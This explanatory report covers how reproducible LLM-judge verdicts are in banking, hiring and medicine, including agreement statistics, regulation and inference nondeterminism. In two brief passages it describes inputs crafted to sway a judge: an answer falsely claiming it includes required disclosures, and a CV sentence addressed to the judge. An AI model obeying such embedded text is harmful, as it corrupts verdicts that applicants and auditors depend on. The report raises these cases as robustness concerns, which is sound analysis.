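# Reproducibility of LLM-based evaluations under reworded and adversarial prompts in regulated fields

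## LLM-based evaluations and what it means to reproduce one

An LLM-based evaluation is a test in which a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, decides whether a piece of writing meets a written standard. The writing may come from another AI system, such as a bank's chatbot, or from a person, such as a job applicant. Practitioners call the deciding model the judge. According to *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), the judge receives one or two pieces of text with an instruction about what to decide, and returns a label from a small fixed set.

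Bellibatlu and colleagues note that LLM judges are cheap and fast, and match human preferences well enough to have displaced human annotators across much of AI evaluation. But a judge's verdict can depend on things that should not matter, such as which of two equivalent phrasings the instruction uses. In banking, medicine or hiring, another party may later have to rerun the evaluation. Whether that party gets "the same result" depends on what has to stay the same and how one counts the differences.

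### From a test question to a reported result

A hypothetical bank has a chatbot that answers questions about an investment fund. Bank policy says that any answer mentioning returns must also tell customers that they may get back less than they invest. To check this, the compliance team writes 100 test questions, such as "What could I earn if I put £5,000 into the balanced fund?" The team sends each question to the chatbot (the system under test) and stores the question and answer as a record. A script then passes each record to the judge, together with the rubric (the written criteria) and an instruction to reply PASS or FAIL. The judge's reply is the verdict on that record. Finally, the script counts the FAILs. Ten FAILs in 100 records make a failure rate of 10%, and this reported result is often the only number that anyone outside the team sees.

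Some records are easy to judge, such as an answer that only quotes past returns, which fails. But if the chatbot writes that the fund "has grown by about 5% a year, though returns are never guaranteed", two careful compliance officers might disagree about whether that tells customers they could lose money. A judge's verdict will probably be least steady on answers like this.

The bank's judge scores one text at a time. Its label could also be a grade, say from one to five. In the other common design, the judge reads two texts and picks the better one, which suits a bank that wants to know whether a new version of its chatbot is better than the old one. Choosing between two answers cannot establish that either complies, since both may omit the warning. The order in which the texts appear also becomes a source of error. An early version of Bellibatlu and colleagues' benchmark always put the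 correct candidate first, so a judge that answered "A" every time would have scored the same as a perfect one.

### Three places where wording enters

The wording of the test question, the judged text and the judge's instructions can each change the outcome. A changed verdict means something different in each case, so it is useful to distinguish them.

If the team rewords the test question as "What return should I expect on £5,000?", the chatbot may leave the warning out of its answer. The verdict then changes because the chatbot, which is the system under test, answered differently, and the judge may have been right both times. To test the judge alone, the team has to keep the stored answers fixed.

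The judged text can carry the same content in different words. "You may get back less than you invest" and "the value of your investment can fall below what you paid in" give the same warning, so a judge that passes one and fails the other is responding to style. Adversarial phrasing can also sway the verdict without improving the answer, as when a chatbot reply ends "this response includes all required risk disclosures" but includes none. A chatbot may produce a line like that by accident, but a job applicant whose CV goes to a judge has a motive to write one.

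The judge's instructions are the part that the evaluator controls completely. One pair from *JudgeSense* is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO.", each followed by the same statement, byte for byte. That two instructions call for the same judgement is itself an assumption. Bellibatlu and colleagues check by program that both versions allow the same answers and that neither inverts the question, but they concede that no such check proves equivalence. The bank could easily mistake "Does the answer mention that the customer may lose money?" and "Does the answer make clear that the customer may lose money?" for paraphrases. The second requires more of the answer, so a judge that returned different verdicts might be reading both correctly.

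### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

Laboratories have long distinguished repeatability from reproducibility. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the current international standard, defines repeatability as how closely independent results agree when the same operator applies the same method to identical items, in the same facility, with the same equipment, within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different operators apply that method to identical items in different facilities with different equipment. ISO treats these as two extremes, with the least variation in results under repeatability conditions and the most under reproducibility conditions, and allows for intermediate conditions in which only some factors change.

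The bank tests repeatability by sending the same stored answers, with the same instructions and settings, to the same model snapshot (a dated version that a provider offers under a fixed name) twice in one afternoon. For a reproducibility test, an external auditor might run the evaluation three months later, from another account and through another supplier's servers.

Under ISO's definition the method stays fixed, so whether an evaluation with a reworded instruction counts as a reproduction depends on whether the exact wording is part of the method. If the bank's procedure prescribes the prompt word for word, an auditor who rewrites it has changed the method. When the procedure prescribes only the rubric, the auditor's own phrasing is ordinary variation between laboratories, and the result should hold despite it. JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of metrology, is more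 permissive and lets the measuring systems under comparison use different procedures. Evaluators would do well to follow its note that a specification should state which conditions changed and which did not, because calling an evaluation "reproducible" without that list conveys very little.

The ISO standard covers only results on a continuous scale, such as a concentration or a length, so it does not apply to pass/fail results. ISO's *Statistical analysis for evaluating the precision of binary measurement methods* (2021) fills part of this gap with two probabilities. Accordance is the probability that two pass/fail results from the same laboratory are identical, and concordance is the same probability for two different laboratories. They are the counterparts of repeatability and reproducibility, and they are easy to estimate for a judge by running it twice and counting the matches.

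Computing uses the words differently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results other people have checked. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped two of ACM's definitions, so a result is now "reproduced" when a different team obtains it with the original authors' materials, and "replicated" when a different team obtains it with materials developed independently. Badges issued until 14 May 2020 carry the opposite meanings. An auditor who gets the same result by rerunning the bank's script has reproduced it in ACM's current sense, but whether it counts as reproduced in metrology depends on what else changed. The metrology meanings apply from here on.

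None of these terms describes validity, which is whether the verdict is right. The nearest ISO terms are accuracy, the closeness of a result to the true value, and trueness, the closeness of the long-run average to the true value. Precision, in ISO's words, "does not relate to the true value". Since nobody can look up the true value, laboratories use an accepted reference value, which may be a consensus among experts. For the bank, this would be the agreed decision of a compliance panel.

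A judge can therefore be perfectly repeatable and wrong. Suppose the bank's judge passes any answer that contains the word "risk". It will pass "this fund suits customers with a medium risk appetite" every time, including when an auditor reruns the evaluation. By design, Bellibatlu and colleagues give their top stability score of 1.0 to a judge that errs on every item, as long as it errs identically under both phrasings.

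Real judges come close to this. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on choices between two answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from 2025, scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself across repeated runs, which would rank it among the best judges if repetition were the only test. But when the researchers showed each pair in both orders, it picked the answer in one position about 69% of the time, while a judge unaffected by order would do so near 50% of the time.

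Adding more models does not necessarily help, because comparing their outputs cannot reveal a mistake they all share. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four models read passages from 15,600 annual reports of US companies and flag any numerical limit that a lender had imposed on the borrower's finances. The models were extracting facts rather than judging answers, but the same reasoning applies to judging. Among the reports where all four models found no limit, an estimated 5.2% did state one (95% interval 2.5% to 9.2%). Gun traced all 16 sampled misses to rules that every model inherited. In one case, all four models correctly found the clause, but the software that checked quotations rejected their findings because the sentence ran across a page break.

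### Counting the differences

Now let the bank run its judge twice over the same 100 stored records.

| | Run 2: pass | Run 2: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1: pass** | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| **Run 1: fail** | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The flip rate is the share of records whose verdict differs between the runs, here 14 of 100, or 14%. Raw agreement is the remainder, 0.86. If both runs sent identical requests, raw agreement is the judge's repeat agreement. If run 2 used a reworded instruction, some of the 14 flips would probably have happened anyway. Subtracting the flip rate on identical requests from the 14% leaves the excess flip rate, the part attributable to the rewording.

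Both runs give a failure rate of exactly 10%, but only three of the ten failed records are the same in each. The rates match because seven records changed from pass to fail and seven from fail to pass. A reader who compared only the rates would see perfect reproduction, while staff who follow up failed records would get two largely different lists.

Raw agreement of 0.86 sounds respectable until one asks what two unrelated sets of verdicts would achieve. If each run passed 90% of records with no regard to content, both would pass a given record with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the runs actually fill:

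kappa = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

Gwet's AC1 has the same form with a different figure for chance. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, starts from the idea that raters guess only on some cases and are certain, and correct, on the rest. A guess is a coin toss, so it produces agreement half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet approximates it from the average pass rate p as 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when passes and fails are balanced and 0 when every record gets the same label. For the bank that gives 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36, and half of it, 0.18, is the chance term:

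AC1 = (0.86 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.83

On a common verbal scale for kappa, 0.22 counts as "fair" and 0.83 as "almost perfect", yet both values come from the same 100 records.

The gap comes entirely from the chance term. As the pass rate moves away from one half, kappa's term climbs towards 1, since two raters who pass nearly everything can hardly avoid agreeing, and AC1's term falls towards 0, since lopsided labels count as a sign that nobody is guessing. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, put it more sharply: when both raters have the same pass rate, AC1's chance term is the probability that two unrelated raters *disagree*. The formulas give the following values for three sets of 100 records:

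| | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the records pass, 14 flips | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| The bank's table: 90% pass, 14 flips | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 90% pass, the two runs unrelated | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

Gwet's AC1 addresses a real problem with kappa, which can seem absurdly low when raters rarely disagree. In one of Gwet's examples, two raters classify 125 people and agree on 118 of them (94%), rating all 118 positive. Kappa is slightly below zero, while AC1 is about 0.94. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, makes the practical case for AC1 using diagnoses of personality disorder. For one disorder, pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of patients, and AC1 was closer to those percentages than kappa was.

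The bottom row of the table shows the problem with AC1, which is still 0.78 for two unrelated runs. Vach and Gerke consider the worst case, in which raters with a 90% pass rate disagree as often as is arithmetically possible. AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. They conclude that nobody should substitute one statistic for the other or interpret AC1 using the verbal scale made for kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) makes the related point that "chance" agreement is never observed and always follows from a model of how raters would behave. The choice of rater model matters for an LLM judge because a judge that passes nine answers in ten regardless of content is a realistic failure, and it resembles the unrelated raters assumed by kappa far more than Gwet's honest guessers.

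Researchers who study LLM judges have not settled on one convention for reporting agreement. Norman and colleagues recommend kappa as the main measure. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it, because the labels in its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and reports raw agreement and AC1 among its main figures. Kappa also needs to be used with care. On one benchmark, Norman and colleagues report agreement with humans of about 0.85 and kappa of about 0.48, and attribute the gap to chance agreement. But at the chance level they cite, one third, agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of about 0.77. The two numbers seem to describe different sets of items, because the agreement figure excludes comparisons that humans called a tie and the kappa apparently does not.

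Kappa and AC1 can move in opposite directions. When Gun changed which documents counted, the models flagged more companies and their raw agreement hardly changed, but kappa rose and AC1 fell for all six pairs of models. The shifts were small, at most 0.016, but kappa could have been cited as evidence that the change improved reliability, and AC1 as evidence that it reduced it.

The rare verdict is the one that matters in a compliance check. Gun also reports a simpler figure that describes it directly, the rate of disagreement among only those cases that at least one of two models flags. In the bank's table, 17 records failed in at least one run, and the runs disagreed on 14 of them, or 82%. If a bank publishes the four counts (83, 7, 7 and 3), an auditor can calculate this figure, kappa, AC1 and the flip rate.

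## Deciding how repeatable the evaluation must be

The bank's two runs disagreed on 14 of 100 records. That may be harmless or disqualifying, depending on how the bank uses the verdicts. The bank should decide how much disagreement it will accept before it runs the test, because a team that sets its limit afterwards will be tempted to put it just above the rate it observed.

The main laws, supervisory documents and standards call for evidence in proportion to the harm a mistake could do, but they leave the organisation to decide how often a repeated evaluation must give the same verdict. Few of them mention LLM judges, so applying them to a judge takes some inference.

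### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act (2024) places its heaviest technical duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI for filtering job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists by name, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

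Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. The provider must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, and the cybersecurity provisions cover inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements and leaves the measurement methods to benchmarks that the European Commission is supposed to encourage.

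Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, so that people can trace risks and monitor operation. Annex IV lists the required technical documentation, including testing procedures, metrics, and test logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible people. Neither provision requires repeated runs to give the same output or limits how much their outputs may differ.

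How these duties apply to a judge depends on what it is used for. A judge that screens CVs for an employer is very probably a high-risk system itself, so Article 15 would apply to it directly. The cybersecurity provisions appear to cover inputs such as a CV containing a line written to sway the judge. The Act does not directly regulate a judge that tests another company's high-risk system, but the judge's verdicts go into the Annex IV test reports, and the accuracy figure in the instructions for use can be no more repeatable than those verdicts. The duties probably do not apply to the bank's chatbot, because answering questions about an investment fund is not on the high-risk list.

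The EU also has a code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI models can sign to show that they meet their separate duties under the Act. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results carry over to real conditions. The code binds the developers that sign it, not a bank that buys access to their models. It sets no tolerance for reproducibility, so a developer using an LLM judge would still have to decide whether the individual verdicts or only the overall score must be the same each time.

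### Bank supervisors in the US and the UK

For fifteen years, US banks based their model testing on SR 11-7, a 2011 letter from the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. A bank whose manual still cites SR 11-7 as the basis for validating an LLM judge is therefore relying on a letter that is no longer in force. Citing SR 26-2 instead would not solve the problem, because a footnote puts generative and agentic AI out of scope as "novel and rapidly evolving".

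The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is one of the agencies that jointly issued the guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) repeats the exclusion and says the agencies plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

The footnote containing this exclusion also expects a bank's own risk management to determine suitable controls for any tool the guidance omits. Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It also contains no numerical tolerance. Its discussion of results that deviate too far refers to the bank's own "established performance thresholds", so a bank that chose to follow SR 26-2 for its judge would still have to set its own tolerance.

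The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (November 2026) introduced a framework for examiners who assess how banks use AI, mainly generative and agentic systems. It suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the technology. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments may present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. By the same reasoning, a bank should decide how repeatable an evaluation must be by what its verdict triggers. An evaluation that can block a customer's payment needs to be more repeatable than one that only adds a line to a monthly chart.

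*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the framework creates no new obligations for banks. Much of the framework's language is about what a bank "may" do. According to the summary, because these systems do not always give the same output, a bank may need to consider how often to validate a system and how independent the validation should be, and its thresholds may reflect the variability it expects. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm, which a bank could miss if it tracked only its chatbot's failure rate.

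Banks that answer to state regulators face similar questions. Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023. The principles took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to calculate capital requirements from their own models. The US guidance defines a model as something that produces "quantitative estimates", whereas SS1/23 also allows for qualitative inputs and outputs and has no exclusion for generative AI. A judge that reads a chatbot's answer and returns PASS seems to fit the UK definition. If so, the principles on risk tiers, performance testing and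 independent validation apply to it, though they set no minimum rate of repeat agreement. A bank operating in both countries could therefore have to validate the same judge as a model in the UK but as something else in the US.

### Medicines, benchmarks and testing laboratories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the clearest method for linking the amount of evidence to the decision. Its January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, covers AI output that supports a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first defines the question and the model's exact role in answering it. It then assesses the risk based on how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence, and how serious a wrong decision would be.

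In one example from the FDA's draft, a model alone decides which trial participants need inpatient monitoring for a life-threatening side effect, which makes the risk high. In another, a model checks how full each vial is, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials before release, which could catch the model's errors. The draft gives no numerical tolerance and does not discuss LLM judges. Its scope would plausibly include a judge that classified reports of side effects for a drug application, and the vial example suggests that less repeatability could be acceptable if a clinician also read every report.

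Guidance on AI evaluation itself is more recent and voluntary. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the replies. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices for reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge". The draft offers practices for choosing, running and reporting benchmarks but sets no limits that a result has to meet.

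The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built its July 2026 guide on that draft and addresses LLM graders directly. Under the guide, evaluators should apply the same criteria, rubric and grader to everything they compare, so that differences in scores reflect the outputs and not the grading. They should also check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The guide does not cover how to interpret results, including how much variation is too much.

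Testing laboratories had to decide how repeatable their results must be long before LLM evaluators did. ISO/IEC 17025 (2017), the international standard for laboratory competence, requires them to evaluate measurement uncertainty, or to estimate it when the test method rules out a rigorous evaluation. They must also keep records that allow someone to repeat the work under conditions as close as possible to the original. A laboratory that declares that an item conforms to a specification must document its decision rule, which describes how it accounts for uncertainty when deciding between pass and fail. The rule must consider the risks of false acceptance and false rejection. The standard doesn't set a tolerance because it covers tests as different as blood analysis and measurements of concrete strength.

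A compliance team doesn't have to follow ISO/IEC 17025 unless it seeks accreditation or a contract requires it. But an LLM judge's PASS closely resembles a statement of conformity, and most evaluations with LLM judges lack a documented decision rule.

More developers will soon have outside auditors. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026), the White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The reported terms do not address evaluation methods, so each auditor will have to settle with the company what counts as getting the same result.

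### Individual verdicts or totals

To turn any of these duties into a criterion, an organisation has to know whether anyone acts on a single verdict. For example, a hypothetical employer receives 5,000 applications and uses one verdict from a judge on each to decide whether a recruiter will read it. If 2% of verdicts change on a second run, 100 applicants would have had a different outcome under that run, even if the same number passed both times.

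Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. The article does not mention repeat runs, but an employer would struggle to explain a rejection if running the system again would have reversed it.

The bank's yearly failure rate can be repeatable even if some individual verdicts are not. If the compliance team reports to the board what share of chatbot answers omitted the warning, and nobody follows up individual answers, verdicts that change in opposite directions cancel out, as they did in the bank's two runs.

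The two requirements are related by simple arithmetic. If *a* records change from pass to fail and *b* change from fail to pass, out of *n*, then:

flip rate = (a + b) / n

change in failure rate = (a − b) / n

A strict limit on the share of verdicts that may change also limits how far the failure rate can move. If a judge changes at most 1% of its verdicts, the failure rate moves by at most one percentage point. Limiting only the change in the failure rate would still allow many individual verdicts to change.

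Evaluating more records makes the overall failure rate more repeatable, but not the verdict on any one record. If verdicts flip independently between runs, with no lean towards pass or fail, the typical gap between the failure rates of two runs (one standard deviation) is the square root of the flip rate divided by the number of records. At a flip rate of 14%, that is 3.7 percentage points for 100 records and about 0.4 points for 10,000. A bank with 10,000 stored answers could therefore report a fairly steady failure rate from a judge that changes one verdict in seven, but using the same judge to assess a single CV would be indefensible.

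This averaging works only when verdicts flip at random. If a reworded instruction makes the judge stricter, most changed verdicts will go from pass to fail, and the failure rate will rise by about as much with a million records as with a hundred. A requirement for totals therefore needs a separate limit on changes that go mostly in one direction.

Many evaluations are first used to report a total and later to make decisions about individuals. A bank may start by reporting the share of answers that failed, then decide to contact every customer whose answer failed. A steady failure rate is then not enough, because the bank needs the same answers to fail when the evaluation is repeated. The team should reconsider how repeatable the evaluation must be whenever someone finds a new use for the verdicts.

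### The cost of a wrong pass and a wrong fail

A flip rate counts changes from pass to fail and from fail to pass equally, but the resulting mistakes rarely cost the same. When the bank's judge wrongly passes an answer, a customer may invest without knowing that they could lose money. When it wrongly fails one, a compliance officer spends a few minutes reading an acceptable answer. For example, the first mistake might cost the bank an average of £500 in complaints and compensation, and the second £10 in staff time.

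Let *q* be the probability that a record breaks the policy. Passing it costs *q* × £500 on average, and failing it costs (1 − *q*) × £10. Failing is cheaper whenever *q* is above 10 / (500 + 10), or about 2%, so the bank should pass an answer without human review only if it is about 98% sure that the answer complies. A record that failed in one of two runs is unlikely to meet that standard, so a person should review it.

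These costs also show which flips to limit. In the bank's table, 7 of the 10 records that failed in the first run passed in the second (70%), while 7 of the 90 that passed in the first run failed in the second (about 8%). If the first run was right every time, relying on the second would cost the bank £3,500 in missed failures and £70 in needless reviews. The overall flip rate of 14% combines both kinds of flip, so the bank would do better to set a separate limit on the share of failed records that pass in a repeat run.

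In hiring, which error is worse depends on whose losses count. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of an employer that might favour recall, to avoid missing strong candidates, or precision, to filter out weak ones. An employer with 5,000 applicants for ten jobs loses little by rejecting a good candidate, because many others remain. The candidate loses a chance at the job, and the employer will probably never learn of the mistake. A criterion based only on the employer's losses would therefore allow many unstable rejections. Since the AI Act's high-risk rules exist to protect people's rights and safety, an employer subject to them should expect to count the applicant's loss as well.

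Money is also a poor measure of irreversible mistakes. Morrison Foerster lists reversibility among the factors a bank may weigh when it classifies a use of AI under the OCC's framework. A bank can unfreeze a card within an hour, but a hospital that wrongly sends a patient home may have no chance to correct the mistake. The harder a verdict is to reverse, the stronger the case for having a person confirm it. If a person does, the repeatability requirement applies to the final decision, and the LLM judge alone can meet a looser one.

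### Which changes the result must survive

A requirement for "the same verdict on a second run" is incomplete unless it specifies the conditions of that run. If the second run repeats the same request a minute later, the bank could meet the requirement by storing the first verdict and returning it, without testing the judge.

Nearly every regulated evaluation must give the same result on a different day and with a different evaluator, because an auditor will repeat it later from another account. It is harder to decide whether the result must also stay the same when the prompt is reworded. Even if the bank's procedure specifies the exact prompt, its policy is about whether customers receive a warning and does not mention prompts. If two instructions express the policy equally well but give failure rates of 6% and 11%, the bank cannot report 6% to its board without adding that the figure depends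 on the wording it chose. A result used to support a claim of compliance with a policy should therefore hold under any fair wording of that policy.

The same reasoning applies to the judged text. An employer's criteria might require five years of nursing experience, but they will not require the applicant to describe it in bullet points, so the verdict should not change if the format does. It also should not change if the CV contains a sentence addressed to the judge that praises the applicant.

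It is harder to require that results stay the same when the judge model changes, since two models can differ for the same reasons as two human experts. Such changes matter most over long periods, because providers retire model snapshots. A bank that compares failure rates for 2026 and 2027 may have used a different judge in each year, so a rise from 4% to 6% could come from the chatbot or from a stricter judge. The bank can avoid this ambiguity by keeping the 2026 answers and having the new judge score them too, which would also satisfy the international guide's advice to use one grader for everything it compares. This remedy is not available for an individual decision. If an applicant appeals after the snapshot has been retired, the employer can only run a different judge or ask a person to decide, and it should choose between these in advance.

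Finally, the result may have to hold when the questions change. NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions that the benchmark represents. If the bank claims only that the chatbot failed on 10 of its 100 test questions, another party should use the same 100 to check the claim. A claim about what customers will experience has to hold for other questions of the same kind, and the bank should expect more variation in the results.

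### Writing the criterion

A criterion also needs a number and a consequence for missing it. Informa Connect, an events company, writes in an article on AI evidence in banking that a number becomes evidence when it comes with a definition, a repeatable procedure and a threshold "with a stated consequence". Without the consequence, a team can note that it missed the limit and carry on.

For individual decisions, an organization can set the limit by counting how many verdicts that change between runs it could handle. The employer with 5,000 applicants might conclude that it could defend, or check by hand, 25 such cases, which gives a limit of 0.5%. For a total, an organization can base the limit on the smallest change that would lead someone to act. If the bank's board would step in after a rise of two percentage points, the judge's instability should account for clearly less than that, perhaps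 one point at most. The following criteria use these illustrative figures.

| | Screening one person's CV | Reporting a yearly failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| What must repeat | Each applicant's verdict | The failure rate across 10,000 answers |
| Error to limit first | Rejecting a qualified applicant | Missing a real rise in failures |
| Changes it must survive | Day, evaluator, wording of the instructions, style of the CV | Day, evaluator, wording of the instructions, replacement of the judge |
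| Limit | At most 0.5% of verdicts change | The rate moves by at most one percentage point |
| If the judge misses the limit | A recruiter reads every rejected application | The bank withholds the year-on-year comparison until one judge has scored both years |

The limits apply to each change separately and to plausible combinations, since an auditor who comes on another day may also phrase the instructions differently. Each limit also needs a stated level of confidence. A trial of 50 CVs with no flipped verdicts does not establish that the judge's flip rate is below 0.5%. The calculation under "Working out how far the reported result can be trusted" gives the number of items required. If the employer cannot test that many, it should openly choose a looser limit or leave the rejections to people.

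## Measuring how often the judge disagrees with itself

An employer that allows at most 0.5% of verdicts to change after a rewording first has to know how many change when the prompt stays the same. Setting the judge's temperature to zero usually makes its replies more repeatable, but not completely repeatable. Many teams never measure the remaining variation because they expect this setting to eliminate it.

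### Why an identical request can return a different verdict

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then normally picks a token at random according to those probabilities, so a judge that gives FAIL a 20% chance returns it about one time in five. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

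Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draw, makes the draw repeat. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the token scores can still vary between identical requests, even with a fixed seed.

The variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of the additions can change the result of a long sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, gives an extreme example. Adding 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

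Each of a judge's scores comes from many thousands of additions, and their order can depend on how busy the server is. To save time, a provider processes requests from several customers in a batch, and the arithmetic routines split up the sums differently depending on the batch's size. The bank's request may therefore get slightly different scores at 10:00 and 10:05 because other customers sent more requests in between. Willison (2025) quotes a post by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that varying load is the main cause of these differences. The post also found that the usual computations rarely contain a step in which processors finish their shares of a sum in an unpredictable order, which was an older explanation.

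These differences are tiny, but they can reverse a close decision. Suppose the bank's judge replies with one word, and a chatbot answer is borderline:

1. On the first run, the request shares a batch with three others. PASS scores 12.4375 and FAIL scores 12.375, which correspond to probabilities of about 52% and 48%.
2. On the second run, it shares a batch with thirty others. The routine groups the same additions differently, and the two scores come out the other way round.
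3. At temperature zero, the software takes the higher score each time, so the verdict changes from PASS to FAIL.

The gap of 0.0625 is the smallest step that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, can represent between 8 and 16. If PASS had led by 3 points, or about 95% to 5%, an error of that size would not have put FAIL ahead. At a temperature of 1, however, the judge would still return FAIL about once in twenty runs. Unlike random sampling, rounding errors mostly change close verdicts. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same effect of last-digit differences when the top two scores are close.

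A judge that writes out its reasons before the verdict chooses hundreds of words along the way. If one early word changes, the rest of the reasoning may change too, which could alter even a verdict that would have been clear as a one-word reply. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size, always taking the highest-scoring token. With 16-bit numbers, accuracy varied modestly on a set of maths problems and on easy coding problems, but much more on hard coding problems.

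Providers also change what runs behind a fixed model name. An undated name can start pointing to a newer model. A dated snapshot prevents that, but the systems that serve the model may still change. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) cites Anthropic's documentation, which says that a model ID fixes the weights (the numbers learned in training) but that changes to the serving systems may cause "minor differences in observable behavior".

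### Batch-invariant inference

An organisation that runs a model on its own servers can remove much of the rounding problem with batch-invariant inference, which performs each sum in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got bit-for-bit identical output in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B. However, batch-invariant inference is slower. ICLR Blogposts' *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* reports that a job's running time rose from 26 seconds to 55 with the first batch-invariant version, then fell to 42 after some optimisation.

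Researchers have looked for methods with less overhead. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size so that the ordinary routines always split the sums the same way. *LLM-42* (2026) argues that constraining every computation is excessive because most rounding differences never change a token.

Always adding in the same order also doesn't guarantee identical results, because the surrounding software may give the arithmetic routines different inputs. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the software may split a long prompt into different pieces or recompute a passage it had previously stored.

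### Zhu and Zhang's failed instrument checks

Zhu and Zhang wanted to test whether a model could predict from a partly finished arithmetic solution whether the final answer would be right. Because they were using the model to take measurements, they first required it to reproduce its own judgments, and they set every threshold in advance. The model failed this requirement in both of their campaigns, so they did not test the original question.

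In the first campaign, one model wrote four solutions to each of 80 problems. A second model, Qwen3.7-plus, read between a quarter and all of each solution and, at temperature zero, gave a probability that the answer was correct. In an early version, the researchers asked it to reply A for correct and B for incorrect, but swapping the labels tended to reverse its ranking of the solutions. They therefore asked every question with the labels both ways round and averaged the results.

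They then repeated a tenth of the measurements during the same run and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The median correlation was 0.40, below the 0.90 they had required. But the median change in the probabilities was only 0.007, well within the limit of 0.03.

The rankings were unreliable because there was almost nothing to distinguish the solutions. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all correct or all incorrect. The smallest gap between two solutions' probabilities was typically about 3 in 10 billion, so even a trivial change could reorder them. More data would not have helped. In a simulation with up to 748,000 calls, the rankings failed to meet the threshold in all 500 attempts.

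In the second campaign, the judge ranked ten solutions at a time. After at least 24 hours, the researchers resent 100 requests, byte for byte, to the same model name. They had required 99% of the full rankings to match, but 78% did. Every request succeeded, and the provider returned the same information about the model both times.

Whether 78% is good enough depends on what the ranking is for. In the same 100 replays, the judge's first choice stayed the same 95 times, and 98.6% of pairs of solutions kept their order. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed only by one swap between neighbours. A bank that needs one PASS or FAIL per answer makes a single comparison, so the full-ranking figure overstates the disagreement it should expect.

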